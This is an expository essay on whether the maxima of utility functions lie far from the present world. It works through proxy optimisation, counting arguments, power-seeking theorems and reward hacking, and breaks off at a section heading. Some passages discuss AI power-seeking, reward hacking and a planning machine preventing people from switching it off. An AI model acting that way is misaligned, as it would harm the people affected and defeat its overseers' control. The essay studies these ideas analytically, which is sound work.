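# How far the maxima of utility functions lie from the present world, and what strong optimisation would do to it

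## What does it mean for a utility function's maximum to be far from the present?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and better states get higher numbers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe the goals of a person, firm or machine. The function's maximum is the state with the highest number that someone could actually bring about. Since the early 2000s, several writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future have argued that, for most utility functions, this state is very different from the present world. If they are right, a powerful agent with almost any goal would change the world greatly, and much of what people value would disappear.

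The argument runs several claims together, and its central word, "far", has at least three meanings that can come apart.

### States, features and maxima

To make this picture precise, people usually treat a state of the world as a list of numbers, each giving the level of one feature, such as one person's health or the amount of forest in a country. With n features, a state is a point in n-dimensional space, and a utility function assigns a single number to each point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a model of this kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. Their model also has a cost function, which gives the cost of bringing about each state. A state is feasible if its cost is within the budget and no feature falls below its minimum level.

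Neth's simplest example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Suppose people's true utility, the utility function that captures everything they care about, is x + y. The best feasible state splits the budget evenly, with happiness and beauty both at about 3.32 and true utility at about 6.64.

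Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, and a planner maximises happiness alone. Happiness is then a proxy, a utility function used in place of true utility because nobody can write down or measure true utility itself. Beauty is an unmentioned feature, meaning that true utility depends on it but the proxy ignores it. The planner spends the whole budget on happiness, so happiness and true utility both end at about 4.25 and beauty ends at zero. Neth notes that a proxy can also fail by including all the right features but weighing them badly, or by tracking something that merely tends to accompany what people want.

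Stretching or squeezing the utility scale doesn't move the maximum, as long as the order of the states stays the same. So the question of where the top-ranked state lies still applies to someone who can only rank states and finds talk of "6.64 units of value" absurd.

The example has a single peak, but most real goals probably have many. Each peak is a local maximum, which has higher utility than the states near it. The global maximum has the highest utility of all feasible states. An optimiser that makes only small changes stops at a nearby local maximum and may never find the global one, much as someone walking uphill in fog stops at the top of the nearest hill. The claim that maxima are far from the present is about the global maximum.

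### Three kinds of distance

In the most natural sense, a maximum is far from the present if its features differ greatly from those of the present world. If the two-feature world starts with happiness and beauty both at 3, the maximum of true utility is about 0.45 units away and the maximum of the proxy is about 3.25 units away, roughly seven times as far. These figures depend on the list of features and on the units. A finer scale for beauty would change them, and a list without beauty would not show the loss at all. This sense of "far" is clearest when the change would be huge on any sensible list of features, such as a change that leaves no people on the planet.

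A second sense is improbability: how unlikely would the outcome be if everyone went on behaving as they ordinarily do? Let Q give the probability of each outcome s under ordinary behaviour, and P its probability once an optimiser is at work. The standard measure of how far P departs from Q is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · log₂(P(s) / Q(s))

The sum is over all outcomes and is measured in bits. It is zero if the optimiser changes nothing, and 10 bits if the optimiser always produces one particular outcome that ordinary behaviour would produce one time in 1,024. It is infinite if the optimiser has any chance of producing an outcome that ordinary behaviour would never produce.

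Distance can also mean the energy, matter, labour and time needed to reach the maximum from the present world. Neth's cost function is close to this, although it assigns a cost to the end state alone and leaves out the resources needed to get there from a particular starting point.

These measures can give very different results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit of improbability and almost no energy, but the difference in features is about as large as possible. A thousand coins laid out heads up are 1,000 bits away from a random toss, yet arranging them takes perhaps a quarter of an hour and changes nothing that anyone cares about. A coastline that engineers hold in place against a rising sea stays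 at zero distance from today in its features, but holding it there costs a large part of a national budget.

People who worry about faraway maxima mostly mean worlds whose features differ greatly from those of the present one. Some proposals for restraining an optimiser instead limit improbability, measured in bits, because an engineer can often compute it. However, a small number of bits need not mean a small change in the world's features.

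### Optimisation as selection

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for states that score high on its goal. The simplest example is generating some options at random and keeping the best. Yudkowsky measures optimisation in bits, by dividing the number of all states by the number that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved, then taking the base-2 logarithm. The best of 1,000 random options typically ranks in about the top thousandth of all states. Since log₂(1,000) is 9.97, that is about 10 bits.

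Each doubling of the number of options adds one bit. Twenty bits take about a million options, and 100 bits take about 10³⁰, which is more than any process could try one by one. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random in the hope of getting a play as good as Shakespeare's; a trillion shuffles would not come close. Strong optimisation therefore needs a model of how the world works, or a process like natural selection that builds on its earlier successes, rather than blind sampling.

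The 10 bits of selection are not quite the KL divergence of the same procedure. Score each option by u, the share of ordinary options that it beats. For a single random option, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n options its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and if there are no ties the KL divergence works out at

log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n) · log₂ e

which for n = 1,000 is 9.97 − 1.44, or about 8.5 bits. The figure is lower because luck varies: about 37% of the time, not one of the thousand options falls in the top thousandth. The procedure also has a ceiling built in. It can make any given outcome at most 1,000 times as likely as before, so an outcome with odds of one in a billion under ordinary behaviour still has odds of no better than one in a million.

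Both numbers depend on what counts as ordinary. Yudkowsky points out that a solution a person finds obvious earns few bits by that person's standard, even though a chimpanzee might never find it. Readers of his post also objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. One of them later proposed using "power" for how improbably good the result is and "pressure" for the effort that goes into the search. In random sampling, the number of trials determines the number of bits, so power depends directly on pressure. But with a clever search, a few seconds of good reasoning can find a better result than a trillion random samples.

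### The smiles example and the unforeseen maximum

The best-known example of a faraway maximum came from a dispute over a proposal by Bill Hibbard (2001). In *Super-intelligent Machines*, he proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. He also warned that a machine which maximised average human happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

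In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly on a mailing list in June of that year. He argued that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than any person could, and molecular smiley faces would not fool it. He added that he had since replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning from people's agreement.

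In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave Hibbard two answers. The first is that the training examples would contain smiles, frowns, cats and cars but no molecular faces, so a concept of "smile" that includes molecular faces would fit them exactly as well as one that excludes them. The second assumes that Hibbard's recogniser is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and everything looks fine. Once it is strong enough, it can fix human faces into permanent smiles and copy them. The utility function stays the same as the machine gets stronger, but the feasible set changes, and the maximum moves with it.

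Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general pattern. Designers choose a goal, U, because they see a pleasant option that seems to score highest on it. Another option, which did not occur to them, scores even higher on U but very low on true utility, V. According to the entry, they miss it because people look for options that are normal and that they would like, so they rarely generate the strange ones. Its other example is a talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI should maximise its progress in compressing what it observes, and expected science and art to follow. Yudkowsky's higher-scoring alternative was a machine that encrypts long streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key to itself.

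Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a more general claim in 2014, in a response on the website Edge to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. AI Impacts reproduces his response in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

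Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (last edited in 2016) applies the remark to smiles. If the goal doesn't specify the size of the faces, a fixed amount of matter yields the most faces when each is as small as the definition allows. In Neth's two-feature world, the extreme comes from a shared budget, because every unit of beauty takes up room that happiness could use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem of this kind for goals that leave features out, assuming that every feature uses up resources. Where features don't compete for anything, nothing pushes the unmentioned ones to an extreme, so Russell is right to say "often" rather than "always".

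The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that maximising some variables probably forces others to odd values, but suggests that this might not happen if the goal only needs those variables at plausible levels. In an example from Yudkowsky's entry, an agent gets utility 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent gains nothing from a fifth bucket, but it can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, so a modest target does not guarantee modest behaviour. However, the example depends on an agent that will go to any trouble for 0.09 percentage points, and a goal that penalised effort even slightly could remove the incentive.

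All of these are thought experiments. They show that a reasonable-sounding goal can have a terrible maximum far from anything its author pictured, but not how common such goals are or whether any real system would reach the maximum.

### Four claims in one argument

Laid out in full, the argument makes four claims:

1. For most utility functions, the maximum lies far from the present.
2. Strong optimisers reach those maxima, or get close.
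3. What lies there is bad by human values.
4. The status quo therefore deserves protection.

Whether most maxima are far away depends on which utility functions are included and how they are weighted. For example, a function that scores states by their resemblance to the present has its maximum at the present state. Almost nobody has proposed giving a machine this goal, but it is a valid utility function, so a claim about "most" functions requires a way to weight it and similar functions.

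Maxima might be far away but harmless because nothing reaches them. The search may stall on a local maximum, or the agent may stop once things are good enough. Neth mentions that philosophers still dispute whether AI systems are utility maximisers.

A distant maximum is not necessarily a bad one either. If the two-feature world starts with happiness and beauty both at 2, true utility is 4. A planner who ignores beauty then moves the world to the proxy's maximum, about 3 units away and nearly as far as it was from the earlier starting point, where true utility is slightly higher, at 4.25. True utility may itself have a distant maximum, which would be the best feasible state by definition. To show that the maximum is bad, the argument needs the goal to be wrong in a way that matters there. How small an error is enough is the subject of a separate claim, value fragility, which holds that slightly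 different values lead to very different places when each is optimised hard.

Protecting the status quo is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other three claims alone. Someone could accept all three and conclude that the remedy is a better goal, or reject all three and still want to keep the present because they are attached to it. "Status quo" can also mean either the world as it is today or the course it would take if nobody intervened. A rule that protected the world as it is today would forbid much ordinary change, including the end of diseases that doctors are already on the way to curing.

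## Are the maxima of most utility functions really far away?

The simplest reason to think the maxima are far away is a counting argument. Suppose the world has N feasible states, m of which are close to the present one. Suppose also that each state's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that no two states tie. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest utility, so the chance that the maximum is close to the present is m/N, the share of feasible states that are close.

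The share of states that are close to the present one is tiny when there are many features. Suppose there are 10 features with 100 levels each and every combination is feasible, which gives 10²⁰ states. If a state counts as close when every feature is within five levels of where it is today, each feature can take 11 of its 100 levels (provided that today's level is at least five levels from either end of the scale). The share of close states is then 0.11¹⁰, or about 2.6 in 10 billion. With 20 features it falls to 0.11²⁰, about 7 in 100 billion billion.

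The figure is so small because all ten features have to stay close at once. Each has an 11% chance of staying close, so on average about one of the ten will. Even with a looser definition of "close", the chance that all ten stay close doesn't reach one half until the close region covers about 93 of the 100 levels of every feature.

The range of states the agent can reach matters more. An agent that can move each feature by at most 10 levels has 21 levels of each to choose from, and the share of maxima that are close rises to (11/21)¹⁰, or about 1 in 640. If the limit is five levels, the maximum is always close. The argument therefore has force mainly for strong agents.

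It also leaves open how much an agent would gain by going all the way to the maximum. The close region of the ten-feature world contains 11¹⁰ states, about 26 billion. If utilities are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the best close state typically falls short of 1 by about 4 in 100 billion. If they are drawn from a normal distribution, the best close state is typically about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 9.3 for the best state overall. In the uniform case, almost any loss of utility from travelling would make the nearby state the better choice.

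### Goals that always favour more

Many real goals are for more of something, such as money, knowledge or paperclips, and few look like random numbers. If utility always rises when one feature rises and the rest stay the same, a state where that feature could still rise on its own can't be the maximum. The maximum must therefore lie on the boundary of the feasible set, where nobody can raise the feature further without giving up some of another.

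The boundary can be far away. Suppose again that every combination in the ten-feature world is feasible, and that utility is a weighted sum of the features. The maximum is then a corner, with positively weighted features at level 100 and negatively weighted ones at level 1. If every feature is currently at level 50, reaching the maximum moves each one by about 50 levels.

But the boundary can also be close. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, where costs rise steeply, the maximum of x + y is on the boundary but only 0.45 units from a present in which both features are at 3. Counting happiness double moves the maximum to about 3.74 for happiness and 2.74 for beauty, which is still less than 0.8 units from the present. Beauty drops to zero only if happiness counts at least 19 times as much. Rising costs keep the maximum away from the extremes, at least when the goal includes every feature.

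Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a model in 2015 in which improvements don't get harder to make. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes it in detail. Their "Bit Universe" has several regions, each consisting of bits that are unspent (1), spent (0) or disordered (X). An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and it can use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If region A has twice the weight of region B, each transfer from B to A loses 1 unit of utility and gains 2, and the thousandth transfer is as good as the first. The agent keeps making transfers until A has no 0s left or B has no 1s left.

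Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent steers the universe into "an extreme of configuration space". They also prove, for a more general model, that an agent with some concern for a region will still take the region's resources when it can gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

Thorstad replies that the weights come from outside the model. If designers gave a large weight to the region where people live, resources would flow into it. He adds that a bounded utility function or risk aversion would make such transfers less attractive. The extreme result therefore depends on the weights someone chose and on the goal being a plain sum with a fixed rate of exchange.

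### What "most" means

Random functions and functions that always favour more are only two kinds among many. We can't find out what "most" utility functions favour by counting them, because there are infinitely many on each side. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So "most" makes sense only relative to a probability measure, which specifies how likely each collection of utility functions is.

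Gallow's own measure is about as neutral as possible. He imagines a superintelligent agent, "Sia", whose desires are completely unknown to us. On this measure, every possible world has the same expected utility for Sia, its utility for a world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and its utility for one world gives no information about its utility for another.

People usually justify such neutrality with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have any goal. But even if every goal is possible, it doesn't follow that all goals are equally likely. Gallow assumes neutrality only to see where it leads. He remarks that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

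The weakest part of the measure seems to be its assumption that the utilities of different states are independent, which allows one extra tree in a forest to turn the best state in the world into one of the worst. But making the functions smoother doesn't by itself bring the maximum closer. Suppose each feature's scale is a loop, with level 100 next to level 1, and a measure over smooth functions stays the same when every function is shifted by the same number of levels along any feature. Each state is then as likely as any other to be the maximum, so the chance of a close maximum is still 2.6 in 10 billion.

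Only a measure that singles out the present changes the answer. Suppose that a proportion p of functions peak close to the present, for whatever reason, and the rest are random as before. The chance of a close maximum is then

p + (1 − p) × 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is almost exactly p unless p is absurdly small. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is nearly four million times what the counting argument gives. Counting supplies only the negligible second term, and the first depends on where goals come from. People's goals refer to the present all the time, since they want to keep their jobs, their friends and the woods behind their houses, so it would be strange to set p at zero. A measure that favours functions with short descriptions doesn't settle the matter either. "As much gold as possible" is short, but so is "change as little as possible".

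### Penalties for change, and goals that are easy to satisfy

Some utility functions subtract a penalty for every change to the world, and even a small penalty can keep the maximum near the present. Suppose the penalty in the ten-feature world with random utilities between 0 and 1 is 0.001 for each level by which any feature differs from today's. There are 1,561 states within three levels of the present, counting all the features together, and the best of them typically has a utility within 0.001 of 1 before the penalty. Going further could then add less than 0.001 to that utility, while each extra level would add 0.001 to the penalty. The maximum is therefore almost always within four levels of the present, and most often exactly three levels away.

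If utility always rises with the levels, as the sum of all ten does, the same penalty does nothing. Each step up adds 1 to utility and the penalty subtracts only 0.001, so the agent takes every feature to level 100. Any penalty below 1 per level gives the same result, and any penalty above 1 keeps the agent from moving. A penalty stops the agent only when it outweighs the gain from the next step, and with this kind of goal that gain never shrinks.

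Other goals have solutions close by. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would only delay the milk. In a large world, even very demanding goals can have nearby solutions. If one state in a billion meets the goal, and these states are scattered at random, the close region of the ten-feature world contains about 26 of them.

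The rest of that world contains about 100 billion more solutions, so an agent with no reason to prefer one to another would almost certainly end up far away. The milk example avoids this because its goal includes "as soon as possible", so long detours lower the agent's utility, whereas Yudkowsky's agent with the cauldron had no such deadline.

### Utilities over whole histories

A utility function can also score a whole history, meaning everything the agent does and everything that happens, from beginning to end. Such functions are central to a dispute about coherence.

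According to coherence arguments, others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, a penny to swap coffee for cocoa and a penny to swap cocoa for tea. After all three swaps, they have their original tea and three pence less. An agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One can easily infer from this that a very intelligent agent must pursue goals.

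In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah denies that this follows. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why, crediting Shah: whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. A robot that twitches aimlessly maximises the function that assigns 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else. One reader of Shah's post noted that, on this view, even a rock maximises something, such as obedience to the laws of physics.

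If utilities are random, the optimal behaviour is probably aimless. Suppose an agent has k possible actions at each of T steps, its actions fully determine what happens, and the utility of each history is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the kᵀ action sequences is then equally likely to be the best. A particular sequence that builds a factory has the same chance as a particular sequence of aimless movements, but there are vastly more sequences of aimless movements.

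This makes a great difference to distance. Put every feature of the ten-feature world at level 50, and let an agent raise or lower one feature by one level at each of 100 steps. If each final state that it could reach gets a random utility, the chance that the best one is close to the start is less than one in a million. If each history gets a random utility instead, the chance is the share of histories that end close to the start, which is about 43%. Most histories wander back and forth and never get far. (With many more steps, even aimless histories drift away.)

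Shah expects a superintelligent system to be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient, but he thinks people may be able to find efficient alternatives. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards goal-directedness, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

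People build and buy most machines for their results, so a measure over outcomes is probably more realistic for machines than one over whole histories. However, this reasoning uses information about how machines come to have goals, which the counting argument leaves out.

### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) defined "most" without choosing a single measure. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates their results in a simplified form. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by a factor γ below 1. Shuffling a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever function one starts with, it holds for most of the shuffled versions.

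Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward that the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

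They prove that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power on most shuffles. They also prove that, at a fork, the act leading to the larger set of futures tends to be optimal. For example, if an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left with fewer options, or shut down for good, most reward functions in this sense favour the right room over the left, and either room over shutdown. The result about forks assumes that no other act leads to the same futures, so it fits irreversible acts better than ones an agent can easily undo.

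*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player either runs into a ghost and dies, or escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four.

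Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a shuffle of its settings can turn every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If n different shuffles do this without overlapping, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. The procedure doesn't have to be good at anything. Picking an outcome at random qualifies, but always running into the ghost, whatever the settings, does not.

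The counting argument is a special case of this theorem. One can divide the far states of the ten-feature world into about 3.9 billion blocks, each as large as the close region, and swap the close region with any of them. So every utility function that peaks close to the present has about 3.9 billion shuffled versions that peak far away.

But not all shuffled functions are equally plausible as goals. Someone might well have a goal that penalises changes to the present world. Shuffling it usually produces a goal that peaks at some arbitrary state that has never existed, yet the theorem counts both equally. Turner and Tadepalli require every shuffled setting to be one the procedure could take, so the theorem doesn't apply if the strange settings are impossible, but it doesn't account for how likely each setting is.

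Both papers also make claims that they do not prove. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. In the later paper, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as learning algorithms become more useful, they will also become more retargetable. They also note that a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it.

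### Gallow's and Thorstad's replies

Gallow finds much weaker tendencies. If Sia has random desires and chooses between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. With more acts the chances can differ, but if Sia can care about every difference between them, each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. That is at least 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

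He does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia's utilities for different worlds are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome then varies twice as much, from one possible Sia to another, as that of an act with four equally likely outcomes, because averaging four independent utilities halves the standard deviation. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

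Sia also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it sees one prize a day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are 26 prizes and it values them at random, the first has a 1 in 26 chance of being its favourite, so Sia waits with a probability of about 96%. This is the same counting argument, with later prizes in place of far states.

The third bias is towards an agent keeping its present desires, since keeping them usually serves them better than adopting new ones would. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, an agent could drift from one goal to another without getting near the maximum of any of them.

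A chance of one half is consistent with a chance of 2.6 in 10 billion because the number of far states matters only if the agent can choose each of them individually. If Sia can choose between 10²⁰ acts, each certain to bring about a different state of the ten-feature world, then each act is equally likely to be the best, and almost all of them lead far away. If Sia can only leave the world roughly as it is or carry out one drastic plan, the plan has an even chance of being better.

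Gallow also warns against equating having more choices with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death, and faces the same choice each time it survives. Other things being equal, it will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices later. He adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely.

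Thorstad objects to counting states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over either of the rooms. If so, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to keep such agents harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer shows that most agents would avoid it.

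The same trick works on the ten-feature world. If we describe the close states in so much detail that each splits into about 3.9 billion, the close region will contain half of all the states. Using the same level of detail everywhere would restore the original share, but what counts as the same level depends on the choice of features and units. Also, an agent that doesn't care about a difference between two states won't give them unrelated utilities.

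Thorstad's other main objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him prefer to rob her, and if blackmail and murder are added as options, most shuffles favour a crime. But this doesn't make him more likely to commit one. That depends on how easily he could have ended up with the shuffled values, and Turner's model doesn't describe how agents learn their values.

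This is a good objection to predicting a particular agent's behaviour from the theorems alone. But it doesn't show that most utility functions have maxima close to the present world, and under a neutral measure most don't.

### Local maxima and better search

Even if the global maximum is far away, an optimiser may never get there. With independent random utilities, a local search usually stops close to where it started. Each state in the ten-feature world has 20 neighbours, one level up or down in each feature, so about 1 state in 21 has a higher utility than all its neighbours. A search that always moves to the best neighbour and stops when none is better takes at most two steps about five times out of six.

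Goals that always favour more of each feature have no such traps in a world where the features don't compete. If utility is the sum of the features, raising any feature by one level increases utility. A searcher that looks only one level ahead can therefore raise all ten features from level 50 to level 100 in 500 steps. So the objection fails for some of the goals with the most extreme maxima.

For goals with many local maxima, a more capable searcher can search farther away. Suppose it first checks every state within five levels in each feature, then every state within ten. The number of states rises from about 26 billion to about 17 trillion, and the probability that the best of them is outside the original region is more than 99.8%. However, utility rises much more slowly than effort. If utilities are normally distributed, 640 times as much work raises the best state from about 6.5 to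 about 7.4 standard deviations above the average. Checking all 10²⁰ states at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

A good model of the world can greatly reduce this work. An agent that expects a higher peak across a valley can plan a route through states that look worse than the present, much as people give up years of income to train as doctors. Trial and error may never find that route. If people switch off a machine whenever it does a little harm, a machine that learns only by trial and error will learn to avoid that kind of harm, but one that plans might foresee a way to prevent people from stopping it.

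Better search also makes an optimiser more retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. A weak local search that starts from the present often ends near it whatever the goal, like the Pac-Man procedure that always runs into the ghost. As search improves, different goals lead to more widely scattered outcomes, and the counting argument begins to apply.

That answers the objection for an agent with unlimited time and energy. An agent with limited time or energy has a reason to stop searching once the likely improvement is worth less than the resources needed to find it. With random utilities between 0 and 1, this point can come very early. The best of 1,000 random states is typically within about a thousandth of the highest possible utility, so searching the other 10²⁰ would add almost nothing.

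## When does pursuing an incomplete goal leave the world worse than it is now?

A distant maximum is worse than the present if its true utility is lower. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that pursuing a goal that leaves something out will, if taken far enough, make the world worse than it was at the start, but only under certain conditions. The philosophical dispute since then has mostly been about what those conditions should be.

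### A person, a robot and a budget

Neth's world of happiness and beauty is a small case of their model, in which a robot changes the world on a person's behalf. True utility and cost both rise when one feature rises and the others stay the same. A state is feasible if its cost is within the budget and no feature is below its floor, the lowest level it can reach. The person gives the robot a proxy utility function that rises with each feature it includes. The robot may take any route through the feasible states, as long as proxy utility eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

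Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers settle for the sum of revenue and engagement quality as a proxy.

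At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are both 7.07, diversity and well-being are zero, and true utility is 14.14. An even split would put each feature at 5, for a true utility of 20. If the site started with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two features at 5, maximising the proxy would lower its true utility from 16 to 14.14.

These figures assume no feature can go below zero. Squaring gives levels of −3 and 3 the same cost, but the model requires cost to always rise with a feature's level, so its theorems cover this example only if the floors are at zero or above.

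### Why the unmentioned features fall to their floors

The model's basic result is that if the robot settles at the proxy's maximum, every unmentioned feature is at its floor. To see why, suppose one of them is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly leaves proxy utility unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on it. It also frees some of the budget, because any feature uses less of the budget at a lower level. The robot can use that budget to raise a mentioned feature, which increases proxy utility, so the original state wasn't the proxy's maximum.

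Neth points out that this proof requires the proxy to increase with its features, but doesn't require true utility to do so. The proof therefore also covers a proxy that is only correlated with what people want. Suppose people care only about x, and a planner maximises y because the two have usually been correlated. Since the proxy doesn't include x, the planner drives x to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

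The assumptions about resources are more questionable. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee objected that the result depends heavily on the "strictly increasing" assumptions, and that a hasty reader could think the paper shows more than it does. In particular, the proof assumes that cutting a feature the goal omits never increases the resources needed for a feature it includes. This is often false. For example, a factory that maximises output still needs workers who are well enough to work, so neglecting their health can make output harder to produce.

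A small change to Neth's world of happiness (x) and beauty (y) shows the difference. Suppose that neglected surroundings make happiness harder to provide, so the budget becomes 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 4/2ʸ ≤ 20. A planner who cares only about happiness now keeps beauty at 1, where 2ʸ + 4/2ʸ is lowest, and happiness reaches 4. The planner keeps beauty above its floor only because it helps to produce happiness.

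The proof also assumes that the robot gives unmentioned features no weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes this assumption. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluator scores only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the agent works for the score instead of for what its employer wants. The agent gives each unscored dimension a share 1 − λ of its true weight.

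Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is scored, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5, the unscored dimension gets 20% of the effort and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, it gets 1% and total quality is about 23% below the best possible. The unscored dimension gets no effort only when λ reaches 1, which is the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study.

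Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions get less effort than they would under the best allocation. This doesn't show that the agent leaves things worse than they are now. Suppose effort is currently split evenly but 36% of it goes to waste, so quality is at 80% of its best. The agent with λ at 0.5 would then improve on the present, while the agent with λ at 0.9 would make things slightly worse.

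### Neth's example, from two starting points

In Neth's original example, whether maximising happiness alone leaves the world worse depends on where the world starts. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the planner ends with beauty at zero and happiness at log₂ 19, or about 4.25, from any starting point. True utility therefore falls by 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3), where it is 6, but rises by 0.25 if the world starts at (2, 2), where it is 4.

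At (3, 3), the world uses 16 of its 20 units of budget. The planner can spend the other 4 on happiness without reducing beauty, which brings the world to (3.58, 3), with a true utility of 6.58. After that, more happiness means less beauty. True utility is back at 6 by (4, 2), and the last quarter-unit of happiness removes the remaining two units of beauty. If the world starts at (2, 2), it uses only 8 of its 20 units. The same planner first takes it to (4, 2), which raises true utility by 2, and then loses most of this gain on the way to (4.25, 0).

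If the floor for beauty is lowered to −3, so that surroundings can be hideous and not merely plain, the planner takes beauty down to −3 and happiness rises to log₂ 19.875, or about 4.31. The planner has given up three more units of beauty for 0.06 more happiness. True utility ends at 1.31, which is now lower than at either starting point.

| Starting point | Floor for beauty | True utility at the start | True utility at the end | Change |
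|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| (3, 3) | −3 | 6 | 1.31 | −4.69 |
| (2, 2) | −3 | 4 | 1.31 | −2.69 |

The planner harms a world that starts at (3, 3) if the floor for beauty is below 2, and a world that starts at (2, 2) if the floor is below about −0.26. If we pick a starting point at random from the feasible states with no negative levels, the planner has about a 42% chance of making things worse when the floor is zero and about a 94% chance when it is −3.

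### What the compactness theorem guarantees

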